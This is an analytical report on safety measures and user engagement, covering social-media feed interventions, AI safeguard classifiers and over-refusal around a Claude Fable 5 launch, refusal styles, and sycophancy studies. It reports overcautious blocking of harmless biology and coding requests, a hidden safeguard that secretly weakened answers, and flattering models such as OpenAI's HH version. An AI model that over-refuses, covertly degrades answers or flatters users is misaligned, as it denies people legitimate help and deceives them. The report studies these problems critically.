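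Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit, equal to about 80% of the time lost on the three treated sites. If every site had hidden toxic posts, some of these users would have had less reason to move, and each company might have lost less time. Users didn't switch to the Twitter app, where the extension couldn't hide anything, and they posted less there too.

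People clicked through to comments 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter, but the number of likes and posts on Twitter didn't clearly change. Engagement fell more among people whose feeds had been more toxic than average before the experiment. The posts and comments that people wrote also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, a benefit that time spent doesn't measure. If a platform hid toxic posts for everyone, there would therefore be fewer toxic replies for each user to read or for the platform to hide.

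The overall fall in engagement in this experiment is significant only at the 10% level under an alternative method that allows for each person's habits persisting from day to day, although the fall on Facebook is still significant at the 5% level. Not every departure from a platform's own ranking lowers engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which reducing posts from like-minded sources on Facebook had no effect on time spent.

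### Toxic posts attract clicks from people who dislike them

Hiding toxic posts might reduce time spent because users enjoyed them, or because the posts provoked people into reading on. To tell these explanations apart, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans. Each participant copied out the text of two posts as practice for a paid job. The first post was the same for everyone. The second was one of four: a post about hating Mondays, the same sentence with one word changed so that it expressed hatred of Black people, an insult with a swear word, or a politer version of the insult.

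The researchers recorded whether each person clicked to see the comments under the second post. Clicking earned the person nothing. They then asked how much the person would want to be paid to copy out 100 similar posts. If people enjoyed toxic posts, they should have accepted less money to copy them.

| | Hateful post compared with mild version | Profane post compared with mild version |
|---|---|---|
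| Clicked to see comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 percentage points (not significant) |
| Payment wanted for 100 posts | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 | 24 compared with 35 | 39 compared with 34 |

The hateful post drew more clicks, although people found it less entertaining and wanted about 5% more money to read similar posts. A feed ranked by clicks would promote that post. A rule against it would reduce engagement but spare users something they would pay to avoid. The model of impulsive users predicts this situation, and the impulse here is curiosity.

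The evidence on payment is fragile, however, because the extra 62 cents is no longer significant when the pilot participants, or those who failed any comprehension check, are excluded. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised their abstract in May 2026, they kept the finding about curiosity and the trade-off with engagement but dropped the mention of users' welfare. About half of the participants in the field experiment answered a final survey, and hiding toxic posts had no significant effect on their well-being or on how much they valued the extension. With only 384 responses, the survey could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

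A filter that hid hatred but left most swearing alone could spare users the posts they like least and might reduce their time on the platform by less, but none of these experiments tested one. People rated the profane post as slightly more entertaining than its polite version, so hiding such posts may take away something users like. The classifier in the field experiment tends to give swearing high toxicity scores even where it does no harm.

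### Random and chronological feeds

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), the economist Aarushi Kalra tested a much blunter change in India on TipTop, a pseudonym for a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users. In February 2023, the platform switched off personalisation for a random 1% of its users. Its recommender uses a form of matrix factorisation, which represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers. Every day, the platform replaced each treated user's list with random numbers close to the average user's, so their feeds no longer reflected what they liked.

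Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi. In the first month, time on the platform fell by 35%, from about seven hours to four and a half. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212, so people spent about a quarter less time on each post. The number of toxic posts viewed fell by 27%, from 19 to about 14.

By these figures, the platform lost roughly 30 minutes of viewing for each toxic post a user avoided. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, the extension removed about 3.5 items a day from each person's Facebook feed and comments, and time fell by 1.3 minutes, or about 22 seconds per item. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and thresholds in different languages, but those differences probably don't fully explain so large a gap. Random selection also discards the music, jokes and devotional posts users came for, whereas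 hiding only toxic posts leaves the rest of the feed as they like it.

The average hides large differences between users. Kalra ranked people by the share of toxic posts in their feeds before the experiment and divided them into fifths:

| Earlier exposure to toxic posts | Change in toxic posts viewed in a month | Change in all posts viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | −49% (from 38) | −23% |
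| Lowest fifth | +3 posts (from 10) | no fall |

A random feed resembles the average feed, so it shows fewer toxic posts to people who used to see many and more to people who used to see few. As a safety measure, it harms this second group. They didn't view fewer posts, even though their feeds changed more than those of users in the middle. Kalra suggests that they came for greetings, such as good-morning messages to forward on WhatsApp, which are hard to find on other platforms. The people with the most toxic feeds tended to be interested in politics, which they could easily find elsewhere, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. The loss of time therefore depends on what rivals offer as well as on how much the feed changes.

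Random selection also reduced sharing of toxic posts by less than it reduced views of them. Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share each one they saw. The platform kept many users who liked such posts and made the posts harder to find.

Platforms that want some of the benefit can randomise part of the feed. In Kalra's model, the number of posts viewed falls in proportion to

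(ln(q / p))²

where p is the share of toxic posts that suits the user's tastes and q is the share in the feed. Suppose a user's tastes correspond to a feed with 10% toxic posts. Reducing the share to 9% gives 0.011, and reducing it to 5% gives 0.48, so halving the share of toxic posts loses about 43 times as much viewing as cutting it by a tenth. In Kalra's simulations for users with a taste for toxic posts, the loss of engagement became the main reason for the fall in toxic sharing only when at least 80% of the feed was random. These figures come from a model fitted to one month of data, and the platform did not test partly random feeds in the experiment.

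A chronological feed is a milder way to switch off personalisation because people still see posts from accounts they chose to follow. Its effects on engagement vary widely. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* cites earlier research in which drastic changes, such as deactivating Facebook or switching to a chronological feed, reduced use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50%.

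Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes the effect of switching to the chronological feed as mild and not statistically significant. The people in the two comparisons started with different feeds, so they may have wanted different things from X. If so, a company can't assume that removing an algorithm would lose as much engagement as introducing it gained.

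The same paper simulated a chronological feed on X month by month. On average, each user retweeted 1.5 fewer posts, but in about a third of the months engagement was higher than with the platform's own feed. That share of months stayed between 33% and 35% however many users were switched to the chronological feed, which suggests that whether engagement rises or falls depends on what is happening that month. A company that tested a chronological feed for a single month could therefore easily mistake a loss for a gain, and adding more users to the test wouldn't prevent the mistake.

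## How many harmless requests do an assistant's safeguards block?

When an assistant's safeguard flags a harmless request, the user gets a refusal or, under fallback, a reply from a weaker model, whereas a browser extension that hides 7% of a feed still leaves plenty to read. Some developers now do much of their safety screening with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. A classifier doesn't change the main model, so it avoids the loss of ability that safety training can cause. However, it also flags some harmless requests, and when dangerous requests are rare, these make up most of what it flags.

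### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 102 is harmful. In general,

P(harmful | flagged) = p · t / (p · t + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, t is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Raising t from 99% to 100% barely changes the result. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000.

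A small false alarm rate per request adds up over a session. If a classifier flags 0.25% of harmless requests at random, a session of 20 harmless requests has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.9975²⁰) of at least one false alarm, and a session of 100 has a 22% chance. Four classifiers for different dangers, each with its own 0.25% rate, would interrupt about 18% of 20-request sessions, although each would look acceptable when tested alone.

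A single flag can also affect the requests that follow. In the apps for Anthropic's assistant, Claude, a conversation that has been switched to the weaker model stays there until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If no one switches back, a 0.25% flag rate sends about 2.6% of the requests in 20-request sessions to the weaker model.

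Flags cluster in certain sessions because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. The same number of flags therefore affects fewer sessions than it would if flags were random, but disrupts each affected session more.

### Thresholds and safety margins

A classifier gives each request a score, and the software blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of the same width, with averages 4.65 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages then gives the rates in the example above. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold, and of better training that moves the averages further apart.

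| Distance between averages | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.65 | 99% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 4.65 | 99.9% | 5.9% | 59,000 |
| 5.65 | 99% | 0.04% | 440 |
| 5.65 | 99.9% | 0.5% | 5,200 |

With the weaker classifier, raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% catches an average of 0.9 more of the 100 harmful requests and flags another 49,000 harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if one missed request does at least 55,000 times as much damage as one false alarm. A developer could easily believe this about requests for help with a biological weapon, but not about requests for a rude joke. A fallback makes a low threshold easier to justify, because if it does a fifth as much damage as a refusal, a missed request has to do only 11,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one.

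The better classifier can catch 99.9% of harmful requests while flagging half as many harmless ones as the weaker classifier does when it catches 99%. A drop in false alarms is an improvement only if the classifier still catches as many harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company chose its thresholds for cybersecurity. Its classifiers are meant to block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from an attacker or a defender. To leave room for classifier error, the company also blocks requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Because of this band, which it calls a safety margin, only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

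### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a larger safety margin than any of its previous launches. It also released the same model with fewer safeguards, named Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted organisations. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and would catch some harmless requests, but that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8.

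That figure includes justified fallbacks, so it isn't the rate of false positives. It is also an average across all users, so it doesn't show how often biologists were affected. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. If biologists had accounted for 4% of sessions, and all of those sessions had fallen back along with 0.9% of the others, the average would still have been just under 5%.

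The early complaints fit this pattern. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation. He said that the coding tool Claude Code switched models on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only a greeting. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory and files, so text that the user didn't type can trigger them, but Famulare said that no files were open. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered a switch in the first week but went through normally a few days later. Such anecdotes can't give a rate, because people whose requests go through don't file bug reports.

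Anthropic compared releasing the model with broad safeguards to delaying it, not to releasing it without restrictions. Anthropic said that refining the biology classifier before launch would have held the model back by weeks or months, and programmers and lawyers would also have gone without it during that time. On this comparison, most users gained from the broad safeguards, and biologists lost nothing they would otherwise have had that summer. This argument depends on Anthropic being willing to delay. If it would have released the model on the same day with narrower safeguards, the false positives were a real loss compared with that version.

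Weak safeguards can also reduce access. After Amazon researchers reported a gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

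That change may have improved safety only slightly. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could find the same software flaws, so an attacker didn't need Fable 5 to find them. But the government could keep the model off the market, and 19 days without it probably reduced users' satisfaction far more than the extra false alarms did.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The launch restriction that drew the most criticism was also the one Anthropic expected to affect the fewest requests. It estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, or about one request in 3,300. Fable 5's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, disclosed that the model would be less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Unlike the other safeguards, this one did not notify users. The developer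 Simon Willison quoted the passage the day after launch in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

Researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours to the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the hidden limit as the damaging part of the company's safety story. Anthropic apologised, replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, and revised the system card to match.

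The company said it hid the safeguard to reduce false positives. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and so produce very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

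Even users who never encountered the hidden safeguard had a reason to object to it. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03% are deliberately weakened. Only about one poor answer in 170 is deliberate, but users can't tell which one, and may waste hours on bad advice that a visible fallback would have warned them about. Counting blocked requests wouldn't measure this loss of trust, and neither would an A/B test if users in both groups had read about the policy in the news.

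### The August update and later versions

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, describing permitted uses in much more detail. It consulted experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology triggered fallbacks much less often, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

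The announcement gives no rates before or after the change. If 95% of biology requests had fallen back at launch, and the mix of requests stayed the same, an 85% cut would leave about 14% falling back. Anthropic also didn't publish the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers caught, though it wrote that the new one would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Its account suggests that the classifier got better at telling requests apart and that Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin, but outsiders can't work out how much each change contributed.

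In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, "false positive" refers to uses that the classifier is not intended to block. If a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus goes to a weaker model, it may therefore not count as a false positive, because the classifier was meant to divert it. Counting every harmless request that the safeguards divert would give a higher rate. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, although professional biologists still couldn't rely on the model for their work.

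For Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin because the model was better at hacking, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also began to allow one kind of harmless request it had blocked, searches for vulnerabilities in source code. The software vendor Waxell quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code users would see around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. The July classifier had raised the number of false alarms, so the reduction since launch would be smaller. If false alarms had doubled from 100 to 200 in July, for example, a 60% cut would leave 80, only 20% below the launch level. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

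Fallback can also make a system slightly less safe. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, according to a system card passage quoted by the developer paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. The weaker fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

Anthropic has kept the same arrangement for its newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards and reports that Anthropic has expanded the programs through which biologists and security teams can apply for the less restricted version.

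Verification helps because it lowers the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose vetted researchers send ten harmful requests per million, compared with 100 from the general public. A classifier that catches 90% of the researchers' harmful requests then misses one per million, the same number as a classifier that catches 99% of the public's. Relaxing the threshold of the weaker classifier in the table to catch 90% instead of 99% reduces false alarms from about 10,000 per million requests to about 380. Students, hobbyists and researchers outside the verification programs don't get this benefit.

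### Why the loss is concentrated

Measured blocking rates for Fable 5 at launch ranged from almost zero to almost 100 percent, depending on what people counted. Apart from Anthropic's two estimates, the figures below come from The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), which collected results from independent testers.

| What was counted | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|
| All traffic, by the AI-development safeguard alone | 0.03% |
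| Sessions with any fallback | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The testers meant no harm, but they chose questions for their difficulty, and difficult science questions resemble the requests that Anthropic wanted to block. For people who never ask about science or security, the rate was probably well below the 5% average.

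The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 retrying every question that Fable 5 refused and once with each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the score on the company's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

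Both GPQA scores come from the same model on the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. The drop shows how much better fallback is than refusal on these questions, but not how much ability the safeguards removed, because they were on in both versions. Opus 4.8's correct answers added nearly 38 percentage points to the score, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the test. A chemistry student using an Anthropic app, where fallback is automatic, would have lost little. A company that built a tutoring service on Anthropic's API would have received refusals on the flagged questions unless it had set up fallback itself.

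The results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that an assistant carries out on its own, are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed without interruption and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder, though some indirect evidence suggests they weren't. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the uninterrupted tasks and 24.0% overall, so leaving out the diverted tasks made little difference to its score. Fable 5's pass rate on diverted tasks was also close to the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored on its own, as one would expect if Opus 4.8 did most of the work on those tasks.

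Even so, the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. If the safeguards diverted 35% of the tasks, the two pass rates would give an overall score of 21.0%. The reported score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted only about 15%. The testers may have weighted the tasks differently or left some out. If Fable 5 would have done as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, the safeguards lowered the overall pass rate by about one or two points, depending on which share is right.

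The most controlled comparison is between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. As paddo points out, none of the tasks is about cybersecurity, yet the cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap. They lowered the score by about 8% on work they weren't supposed to affect.

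That estimate has two weaknesses. The 5.1-point gap amounts to only three or four tasks, and with a standard error of about two points for each score, it is just short of significance at the 5% level if the errors are independent. Anthropic also attributes the gap, in a footnote, to its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", not the ones customers got. If the loss shrinks in line with the 60% cut in false positives, customers lose about two points, which an engineer who works on such tasks every day would still notice.

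### What the model itself refuses

A model can also refuse a harmless request without any classifier, because its safety training has made it too cautious. This seems to be much rarer than blocking by classifiers for Anthropic's recent models. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model "rarely over-refused" harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards. The result therefore doesn't describe what a Fable 5.1 user experiences.

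In Anthropic's tests on coding requests related to cybersecurity, the company's smaller model Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

A current over-refusal rate is therefore meaningful only if we know which requests were tested, whether the classifiers were on, and whether a fallback counts as a refusal. The 4.22% rate for Llama-3-8B, a small model, is a share of prompts chosen to provoke refusals. Fable 5's figures instead count fallbacks, which occurred in about 8% of benchmark tasks and under 5% of ordinary sessions. These numbers can't show which assistant a given user would find more obstructive.

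### How users judge refusals and partial answers

The most direct evidence on how refusals affect approval comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that collects blind votes between two models' answers. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Stefan Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from refusals for technical reasons, such as a model's inability to open a web page. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than either technical refusals or ordinary answers. People seem to mind a refusal more when the model could have helped.

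The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive requests, such as those involving illegal content, and for detailed refusals that addressed the specific request. Explaining a refusal therefore appears to help, but the votes can't prove it because models that write detailed refusals may be better in other ways.

The votes probably exaggerate how much a refusal lowers satisfaction in normal use. A voter often sees the refusal next to a full answer from another model, while someone who uses one assistant doesn't. Some voters also ask for dangerous material on purpose to see what happens, and their disappointment isn't something a developer should try to avoid. But the votes leave out people who gave up on an assistant after several refusals.

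Replacing voters with AI judges would introduce a different error. In a second 2025 paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch found that two language models rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than people did. A developer who relied on such judges would underestimate how much users dislike refusals.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses, which varied in the motive behind the request and the way the assistant declined. The style of the response affected their evaluations much more than the motive did. Partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on, worked best, reducing negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

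This result suggests that much of the dissatisfaction comes from getting nothing useful rather than from missing the dangerous details. Zheng and colleagues also found that the nine language models they examined rarely gave partial answers unprompted, and that the reward models used in training undervalued such answers. Training on those rewards would make assistants less likely to give partial answers, even though people dislike them less than refusals. But study participants don't depend on the answers they get, and a toxicologist who needs an exact dose might find a general overview almost as useless as a refusal.

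None of these studies tested fallback. Anthropic described a reply from Opus as "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is plausible because most people would prefer a slightly weaker answer to none. The benefit probably depends on the task. Users may not notice the difference when they ask about a lab result, but a switch midway through a long programming job can interrupt work that the weaker model can't finish. Some users reported sessions stopping mid-task, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

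### OpenAI's change to safe completions

In August 2025, with the release of GPT-5, OpenAI changed its safety training to encourage partial answers. The older method taught a model to classify a request as safe or unsafe and then either answer fully or refuse. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains that this works badly for dual-use questions, because a student and an attacker can use the same words and the model can't distinguish them.

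The new method evaluates the answer instead of the request. During training, an answer that breaks the safety rules receives a penalty that grows with the severity of the breach, while one that follows them earns a reward based on how helpful it is. The model can earn that reward by meeting the request directly, or by explaining why it can't and offering a safe alternative. A bare refusal avoids the penalty but earns little, so training pushes the model to offer something useful.

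Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about a hazardous chemical and ten of them mean harm. A full answer is worth 1 to each of the 990 honest users. General safety information alone is worth 0.6, and the other 0.4 comes from details that would also help an attacker.

| Policy | Value to honest users | Attackers who get the details |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fully | 990 | 10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
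| Safe completion | 594 | 0 |

The safe completion protects against attackers as well as the refusal does, keeps 60% of the value, and doesn't depend on identifying which users are honest. If nearly all of the value came from the dangerous details, the safe completion would be little better than a refusal.

OpenAI reported that the method made models both safer and more helpful, especially on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Comparing GPT-5 with the company's earlier model o3 can't isolate the method's effect, because the two models differ in much more than safety training. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments that varied the training method, with similar results. Helpfulness scores don't directly measure user satisfaction, but the higher scores are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer partial answers to refusals.

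Safe completions rely on the model to recognise which details are dangerous. When it misjudges them, it releases information that a refusal would have withheld. That risk is small for most topics compared with the benefit of answering hundreds of honest users, but a developer may still prefer a separate classifier with a wide safety margin for biological weapons, because one missed request could do more harm than tens of thousands of fallbacks.

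## Does immediate approval measure lasting satisfaction?

Studies of refusals rely on votes and ratings, which record what people think of an answer within minutes of reading it. These early judgments are a fair guide to lasting satisfaction if people can tell a good answer from one that merely pleases them. Sycophancy, an assistant's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them against the facts or their interests, makes the two harder to tell apart. A developer who trains an assistant to stop flattering people may see its ratings fall even if users end up better off.

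### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. By April 2025, the share of users who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. To update GPT-4o, the default model, engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH performed best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

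The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tested HH by talking to it. The team thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company put the test results ahead of the testers' doubts.

OpenAI finished releasing HH, a version of ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that it was calling them geniuses, and it told one user that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

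OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer has the higher weighted total as long as users' ratings get less than 43% of the weight. If three changes each add 15 percentage points to that weight, any two leave the frank answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering one ahead, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

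OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But users had both given HH, the version it released, more thumbs-up ratings and come back to it more often, so merely replacing ratings with daily return would have led to the same release.

The withdrawal doesn't prove that most users disliked HH, because the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Flattery also probably worked better in the A/B test than after the release, because a person in the test who was told their idea was brilliant didn't know that thousands of others were being told the same thing. The praise lost its value when people compared answers in public after the release.

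### Complaints about GPT-5

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the version the company restored was also sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users, however, found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

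In October, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be a friend again, and customers can now choose a personality for it, such as "friendly" or "quirky". The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who saw the message, he told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

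That 5% was a target for growth, not an estimate of how much approval the safer model had lost. OpenAI has published no figure for that loss. Rivals were gaining, which could have slowed ChatGPT's growth even if users liked GPT-5's manner. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of GPT-5 that differ only in how readily they validate users. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much the safer model reduced approval, though it is good evidence that managers believed it did and that competition pushed them to win approval back.

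OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most people had evidently moved on by then, but the figure understates demand because only paying subscribers could still select the model and because it excludes anyone who had already quit. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still several hundred thousand people. The loss may have been severe for them, as it was for the biologists whom Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked, while the average user hardly noticed.

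### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

Controlled experiments can vary sycophancy while holding the underlying model constant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. One version of the assistant endorsed the participant's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, were 13% more willing to return to it, and trusted it more.

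Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so their result combines the pleasure of agreement with the annoyance of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, separated the two by using a second model to remove any validating language from a neutral assistant's answers. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, well above the one third expected by chance, and the rest were split between the neutral assistant and a challenging one. People who chose the sycophantic assistant mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice.

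Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users want more agreement than assistants already offer. They compared GPT-5.4-mini without instructions to three versions with instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful, while the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions were told to put more weight on agreement. In one test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. In another, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

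| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 81.9% | −0.64 |
| No instructions | 50% | 59.6% | – |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 44.7% | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 8.7% | −0.12 (not significant) |

The version that best resisted pressure had the lowest satisfaction, but making the model more sycophantic didn't raise satisfaction. (The last two figures in the final column come from subtracting the reported differences.) So satisfaction seems to peak near the model's original level of agreement. If the peak is smooth, the earlier argument about small shifts applies, and a developer who went halfway towards the objective version might lose only a quarter of the 0.64 points, or about 0.16. Naveed and Fain didn't test a halfway version. They also didn't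 vary tone and agreement separately, so some of the 0.64-point loss may come from bluntness, which a developer could soften without making the assistant less accurate.

A much larger experiment also found no demand for extra flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions across 30 tasks, on matters such as investments, charitable giving and stock prices. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's initial leaning. Prompting it to be more sycophantic widened the gap to 59 points. Users rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of five) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). About 65% of users on average wanted to use the assistant again, and the share was 1.5 points lower for the more sycophantic version, a difference significant only at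 the 10% level.

These experiments suggest that a rule against making an assistant more sycophantic than today's models reduces approval very little, but a rule that makes it much less sycophantic reduces approval more. The HH test doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because users preferred HH to a less sycophantic version that was already agreeable. HH's other improvements, including to its memory, may explain part of its success. OpenAI's users were also asking about their own lives and plans, and people probably welcome praise more there than in an investment task set by a researcher.

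### What agreement does to users' judgement

In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the sycophantic version left people 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. After reading a sycophantic answer, 50% apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 75% after a critical answer.

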